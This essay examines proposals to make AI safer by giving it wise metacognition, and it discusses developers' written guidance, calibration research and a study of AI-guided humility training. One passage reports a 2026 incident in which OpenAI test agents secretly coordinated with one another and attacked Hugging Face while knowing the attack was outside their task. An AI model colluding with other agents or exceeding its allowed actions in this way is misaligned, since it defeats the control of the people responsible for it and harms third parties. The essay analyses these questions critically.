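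The lack of feedback within the network also matters less when a model can write out its working. It can generate a judgment, then process that text and use it in what it generates next. Most of the information in the activations never reaches the text, but enough does for a model to be able to detect a contradiction between two lines of its working.

The rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku is more direct evidence against the objection about planning. But a couplet is a short and familiar form, and the models in Fan and colleagues' exams failed to plan how to divide a limited budget among 20 questions. These results could mean that the architecture permits planning but training has not yet taught models to do it well, or that there is a limit on how far ahead such models can plan.

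The training results favour the more optimistic view, at least for monitoring. Damani and colleagues improved confidence judgments by changing the reward, without adding parts to the network. Nobody has shown the same for weighing several people's interests. The case for a different architecture would be much stronger if training on many kinds of quarrel improved a model's advice only on similar quarrels, while a system with an added component did well on new kinds.

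### Developers' written guidance

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions in the document but generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, partly because a rigid rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the user, might come to put protecting itself above helping the user.

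This resembles the difference between Daphne and a doctor who defers in every case. Anthropic wants the model to understand why a response is appropriate, so that it can recognise when the reason no longer applies. A drawback of relying on judgment is that outsiders find it harder to check whether a model has judged well than whether it has followed a rule.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the editions published in 2025, gives a more explicit order of preference for answers:

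confident and right > hedged and right > no answer > hedged and wrong > confident and wrong

A benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining gives the last three the same score. The order also doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than another, and how sure a model should be before it answers depends on those differences.

Şenol and colleagues' results show that models can behave very differently despite broadly similar guidance. The four Claude models had the highest scores, while most of GPT-5.4-mini's answers were wrong and given without qualification, which OpenAI ranks as the worst kind of answer. The comparison can't show that Anthropic's document works better, because the companies' models also differ in size, training text and many other respects.

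The effect of instructions in a prompt is easier to measure, and it varies widely. A short instruction from Sun and colleagues made GPT-5 far more likely to disclose conflicting evidence. But when Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of correct answers it abandoned only fell from 7.9% to 7.3%. To measure what a constitution adds in training, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's constitution omits the passages on uncertainty, and then test both on the same mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions.

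## The proposal to make AI safer by making it wiser

Johnson and colleagues argue that building metacognitive strategies into AI would make it safer as well as more useful. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson says that nobody would give the nuclear codes to a toddler, even one who was the smartest person in the world. The comparison is a good reason to think that safety requires more than intelligence, but it doesn't show that wisdom would be enough, since a thoughtful adult could also misuse the codes.

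### Good strategies instead of the right values

AI alignment means ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the danger of misalignment with a hypothetical machine whose goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the Earth into paper clips and kills everyone in its way. Johnson and colleagues take two concerns from the story: goals set in advance are likely to be badly specified or go out of date, and a powerful AI could be hard to stop once it was pursuing the wrong goal.

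They also doubt that there is one right set of goals to give a machine. Some people want chatbots only to provide accurate information, while others also want them to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Even people who care only about well-being can disagree about how to measure it. Suppose one policy leads to a world of 10 billion people whose lives each rate 7 out of 10, and another to a world of 12 billion whose lives each rate 6. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total (72 billion against 70 billion), so an AI could not maximise both average and total well-being.

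Values also change over time. An AI aligned with the common values of 1750 might have helped preserve slavery, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes. Johnson and colleagues worry that aligning AI with current values would entrench those values and hold back social progress.

They therefore suggest that developers engineer wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". They propose giving AI good strategies for reasoning about conflicting values, such as refraining from any action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. The AI would also need metacognitive strategies to find out what those norms are and to avoid overconfidence.

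The second part is to fit AI into institutions. Governments and markets already manage people's conflicting interests, ideally by directing them towards something useful. Johnson and colleagues want to treat AI as a new kind of agent within such institutions, where people and machines would keep revising their values together. They would do this through reflective equilibrium, a process in which people adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit.

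The idea that strategies are easier to agree on than values has some merit. People who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can still agree on what makes a trial fair. But a strategy can also favour one side, as the rule about refraining from action shows. Suppose a hospital's AI knows that a patient has a gene that raises the risk of cancer, and the patient refuses to tell her sister. Telling the sister would break confidentiality, but she could die if she isn't told. The rule blocks the action that risks harm, so the AI keeps quiet, which in practice puts confidentiality first.

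Learning more about both norms would help the AI recognise this conflict, but it would not determine how much weight each norm deserves. Perspective-taking has the same difficulty. Johnson and colleagues mention disagreement over whether AI should serve human well-being or the whole biosphere. An AI that balances viewpoints has to decide whether to include the interests of animals, which is part of that disagreement.

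The proposal may therefore reduce how much people have to agree on, but some value judgments remain. It also leaves developers with much of the technical problem of alignment, since they would still have to make sure a model had adopted the strategies and was not just imitating them.

### The expected gains

Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to be more robust, easier to explain, more cooperative and safer.

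They call an AI robust if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, is not systematically mistaken, and copes with new situations. A wise AI would reject strategies that led it to treat comparable cases too differently. It would look for gaps in its training data, perhaps request more data, and lower its confidence when a situation was new. Damani and colleagues' training results suggest that better confidence judgments are achievable. Finding gaps in training data is harder, because a language model cannot normally reread the text it learned from. Consistency can also conflict with context-adaptability, because a check that rejected unusual answers could push a model towards the stock answer to a familiar problem even when an important detail had changed.

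Wiser AI might be easier to explain, but how much easier depends on how self-explanation works. If people can observe some of the strategies that guide them, and AI could do the same, better metacognition should lead to more accurate explanations. If people mostly infer their reasons afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest, wiser AI might give explanations that are more useful but no more accurate. Such explanations have some value, partly because someone who has given a reason in public may feel bound to act on it later. But they could mislead a person checking whether an AI has a dangerous goal.

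Cooperation requires partners to understand one another, communicate, and make promises that others can believe. People keep promises partly because others may punish them if they don't, and partly because they would feel shame or guilt. An AI may not share these emotions, which gives its partners less reason to trust it. Johnson and colleagues think wise metacognition would help an AI find out what its partners can do, so that it doesn't overestimate them. This would help the AI understand its partners, but it would not replace shame and guilt as a reason to believe its promises.

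The argument that wiser AI would be safer is most convincing for everyday failures, such as the shoddy surgical robot, incompetent tax advice and biased parole algorithm that Johnson and colleagues mention. A surgical robot that could tell when it was unsure might stop and let the surgeon take over. Researchers test the same kind of monitoring and control, with lower stakes, when they study abstention and delegation. Such monitoring and control address harm caused by incompetence, but the paper-clip machine is dangerous because it competently pursues the wrong goal.

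### A wise system with the wrong goal

A system can monitor itself well and still have the wrong goal. If the paper-clip machine had all six of Johnson and colleagues' strategies, they would help it make more paper clips. Intellectual humility would lead it to notice gaps in its knowledge of metalworking, and epistemic deference would lead it to follow engineers' advice. By considering other people's perspectives, it could predict who would try to switch it off.

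Johnson and colleagues could reply that a humble machine would also doubt its goal. If it was unsure what its owner meant, it would ask. Whether it would do so depends on what it cares about, however, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that an AI is 90% sure its owner wants a factory to keep running overnight. If she does, running it is worth 10 points to her, and if she doesn't, it costs her 200. Asking costs 1 point, and the factory stays off if she says no. For an AI that cares about what its owner wants, the expected values are:

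run without asking: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

ask first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

This AI should ask. Now suppose another AI cares only about paper clips, and a night's production is worth 10 points to it whatever the owner wants. Running the factory without asking is worth 10, while asking and obeying the answer is still worth only 8. The second AI has no reason to ask, even though it knows as much about its owner's wishes as the first and is just as aware that it might be wrong about them. Humility about the goal makes the first AI safer only because it already wants to do what its owner intends.

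*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a related distinction. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If this is right, making a system more intelligent will not automatically make it wise, so developers have to build wisdom in separately. In the paper, the role of wisdom is to question whether a system should pursue a goal at all. A paper-clip machine that never did this would not be wise, however well it managed its strategies. This definition avoids the objection, but a component that rejects bad goals needs a standard for judging them, so the disagreement about values returns.

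Johnson and colleagues find a different reason for optimism in people with wise metacognition, who tend to be more cooperative and more oriented towards the common good. They suggest that "perhaps" wise AI might be too, but the evidence comes entirely from people, most of whom already care about someone else. A machine could get better at weighing viewpoints without coming to care about anyone.

The correlation may also arise partly from how psychologists define wisdom. If a test gives credit for balancing different people's interests, people who care about others will tend to score well on it, even if intellectual humility by itself makes no one kinder. To test whether the link carries over to machines, researchers could train a model in humility and context-adaptability on problems that involve no other people, such as diagnosing engine faults, and then check whether it had become fairer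 in economic games or in advice about quarrels. Longer reasoning sometimes made models less cooperative in the games described earlier, so better reasoning may not lead to better treatment of others.

Better self-monitoring might also weaken human oversight, because a system that understands and controls more of its own processing could be harder for people to check.

### Who decides what counts as wise

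Someone has to choose the strategies and judge whether an AI system uses them well. At present that would mostly be its developers, drawing on models of wisdom that psychologists built from studies of people. *Architectural Wisdom* notes that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence, which has benchmarks.

Human wisdom may also be the wrong standard for a machine. Johnson and colleagues point out that human metacognition largely serves to save mental effort. An AI with far more computing power might sensibly examine a hundred scenarios where a wise person would consider three. People also leave much of their thinking to others, through the division of labour and institutions that produce knowledge, while an AI may rely more on its own large store of information. But computing costs money, and rules of thumb are useful to any person or machine that lacks complete information, so human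 and machine wisdom could turn out to be similar.

If they do diverge, people may struggle to judge an AI's choices. Suppose an AI recommends closing a profitable factory after considering many scenarios that no human expert has examined. A panel of wise people might reject a good recommendation because they would not have made it, or accept a bad one because its explanation sounded thoughtful. Johnson and colleagues ask how people would know if an AI became wiser than humans, and leave the question open. They conclude that advance tests can never fully establish whether an AI is wise, so society should bring it into real decisions slowly.

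Courts and regulators could help judge what an AI did without first agreeing on a theory of wisdom. But they influence people partly through fines, prison and loss of reputation, and it is unclear what would deter an AI. They can punish the company that runs the AI, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but this works only if the company can control the system.

### Replies to the doubts

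Johnson and colleagues anticipate the worry that trying to build wise AI might fail or produce something harmful. They concede that trying would add risks compared with halting all AI progress. But they argue that the realistic alternative is for developers to keep making AI more capable without making it wiser, and that this would be worse.

This comparison leaves out the options in between, such as slowing down or pausing the riskiest work. It also treats wisdom and capability as separate, although several of the expected gains are gains in capability. An AI that copes better with new situations and knows when to seek information will be better at most tasks, including harmful ones. Work on metacognition could therefore speed up the progress that worries Johnson and colleagues. It makes AI safer overall only if it prevents more harm than the added capability makes possible.

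Their second reply is that, at least in the medium term, AI will remain a tool that people use and work with rather than act autonomously. The article appeared in February 2026, and events that summer made this harder to believe. In July, during internal security tests at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), treats the incident as a warning that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, concludes that agents knew the attack was outside their task and sometimes had ethical doubts, but that this very rarely limited what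 they did.

The agents were running with reduced safeguards, so everyday products may not behave this way. But the incident does show that developers can lose control of an AI they intended as a tool. The second reply is therefore only weakly reassuring unless developers take steps to keep it true.

The incident also leaves open whether wisdom would have helped. Many of the agents seem to have recognised that they were doing something wrong and carried on. They may have failed to control their behaviour, which better metacognition might correct. Or they may have cared more about passing the test than about staying within its limits, in which case the problem was their goal. OpenAI now plans to reward models more widely for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It would support the first explanation if models trained this way also stopped in situations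 unlike those in training, and the second if they stopped only where they expected someone to check.

Johnson and colleagues' third reply is that the four expected gains would reinforce one another. For example, an AI that was easier to explain would be easier for people to correct, which would make it more robust. Cooperation would improve safety by helping AI to act on shared values. The safety benefit depends on whom the AI cooperates with. The agents in the July incident cooperated with one another, but not with the people responsible for them. METR found that some of the agents put their own tasks at risk to help the others, and that together they achieved things no single agent could have done.

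### Whether AI can make people wiser

If AI remains a tool, its effect on its users' wisdom matters as much as its own wisdom. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people might leave reflection to AI and become less wise through lack of practice, or that AI might support their thinking much as an artificial limb supports movement.

There is some evidence that AI can help. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, assigned 400 adults in the United States at random to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Half of them had a conversation designed to increase their intellectual humility. It had three stages of about four minutes each:

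1. The participant recalled what intellectual humility involves and explained it in her own words.
2. She applied it to given situations and analysed her responses.
3. She came up with situations in which humility would help, or in which a lack of it would cause problems, and explained why.

The model kept its replies short and ended each with one open question that built on what the participant had said. The other half of the participants had an equally long conversation about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

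Participants rated six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7 before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and 14 days later. Their score was the average of the six ratings. Immediately after the conversation, scores had risen by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. The difference was the same two weeks later, when 346 of the 400 participants had complete results.

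Mahjabin and Baten call this a moderate effect, with a standardised size of 0.46 at first and 0.41 after two weeks. They appear to have compared the difference between the groups with how much individual participants' scores changed, and most people's scores changed little. Compared with how much people differed from one another at the start (a standard deviation of 0.76), the effect is about 0.19 / 0.76 = 0.25, which is usually considered small. It is roughly like an average participant raising one of her six ratings by one point.

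The average hides some larger changes. A questionnaire score varies a little by chance, so the researchers calculated how much one person's score had to change before they could be fairly confident that the change was real:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − α)

SD is the standard deviation of the starting scores, and α measures how consistently the six items go together, with a maximum of 1. With an SD of 0.763 and an α of 0.864, the result is 0.78 points. In the humility group, 29 people (14.5%) improved by at least this much, compared with nine (4.5%) in the control group, so the conversation seems to have made a clear difference to about one person in ten.

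The main weakness is that participants rated their own humility. They had just spent 12 minutes discussing why it is good to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, be open to opposing views and revise one's beliefs, and the questionnaire covered the same three things. Some may have learned which answers sounded best. Because the effect lasted, a brief wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation, but people can remember a lesson for two weeks without acting on it. Mahjabin and Baten reply that earlier research links scores on such questionnaires to behaviour, including seeking information and acknowledging one's limits. They also argue that behaviour is hard to interpret, since someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict.

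Tests with right answers would avoid part of this problem. Two weeks after the conversation, participants could answer factual questions, receive advice from advisers of known reliability, and decide whether to change their answers, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. If the conversation had made people humbler in a useful way, they would defer more often to reliable advisers but not to unreliable ones.

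The experiment also can't show that the AI was necessary, because nobody had the same conversation with a person or worked through the questions on paper. An AI could be useful even if it did no better than a human teacher, since it can hold thousands of these conversations at once.

The result doesn't settle the worry that people will let AI reflect for them, because the model in this experiment asked questions and the participants had to supply the examples and reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel usually gets a finished judgment, so the chatbot does most of the reflecting. Its advice can even be harmful, as when flattering advice made participants in Cheng and colleagues' study less willing to repair their relationships. A wise AI adviser would avoid the flattery, but its users might still get less practice at seeing the other side.

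A longer experiment could compare these uses. For several months, one group would take their personal problems to an AI that gave balanced advice, a second would take theirs to an AI that mainly asked questions, and a third would use no AI. Everyone would then write about a new quarrel without AI, and raters who didn't know who was in which group would score how wisely each person reasoned. If the balanced-advice group did worse than the group that had used no AI, that would support the worry about lost practice, even if the advice had been good.
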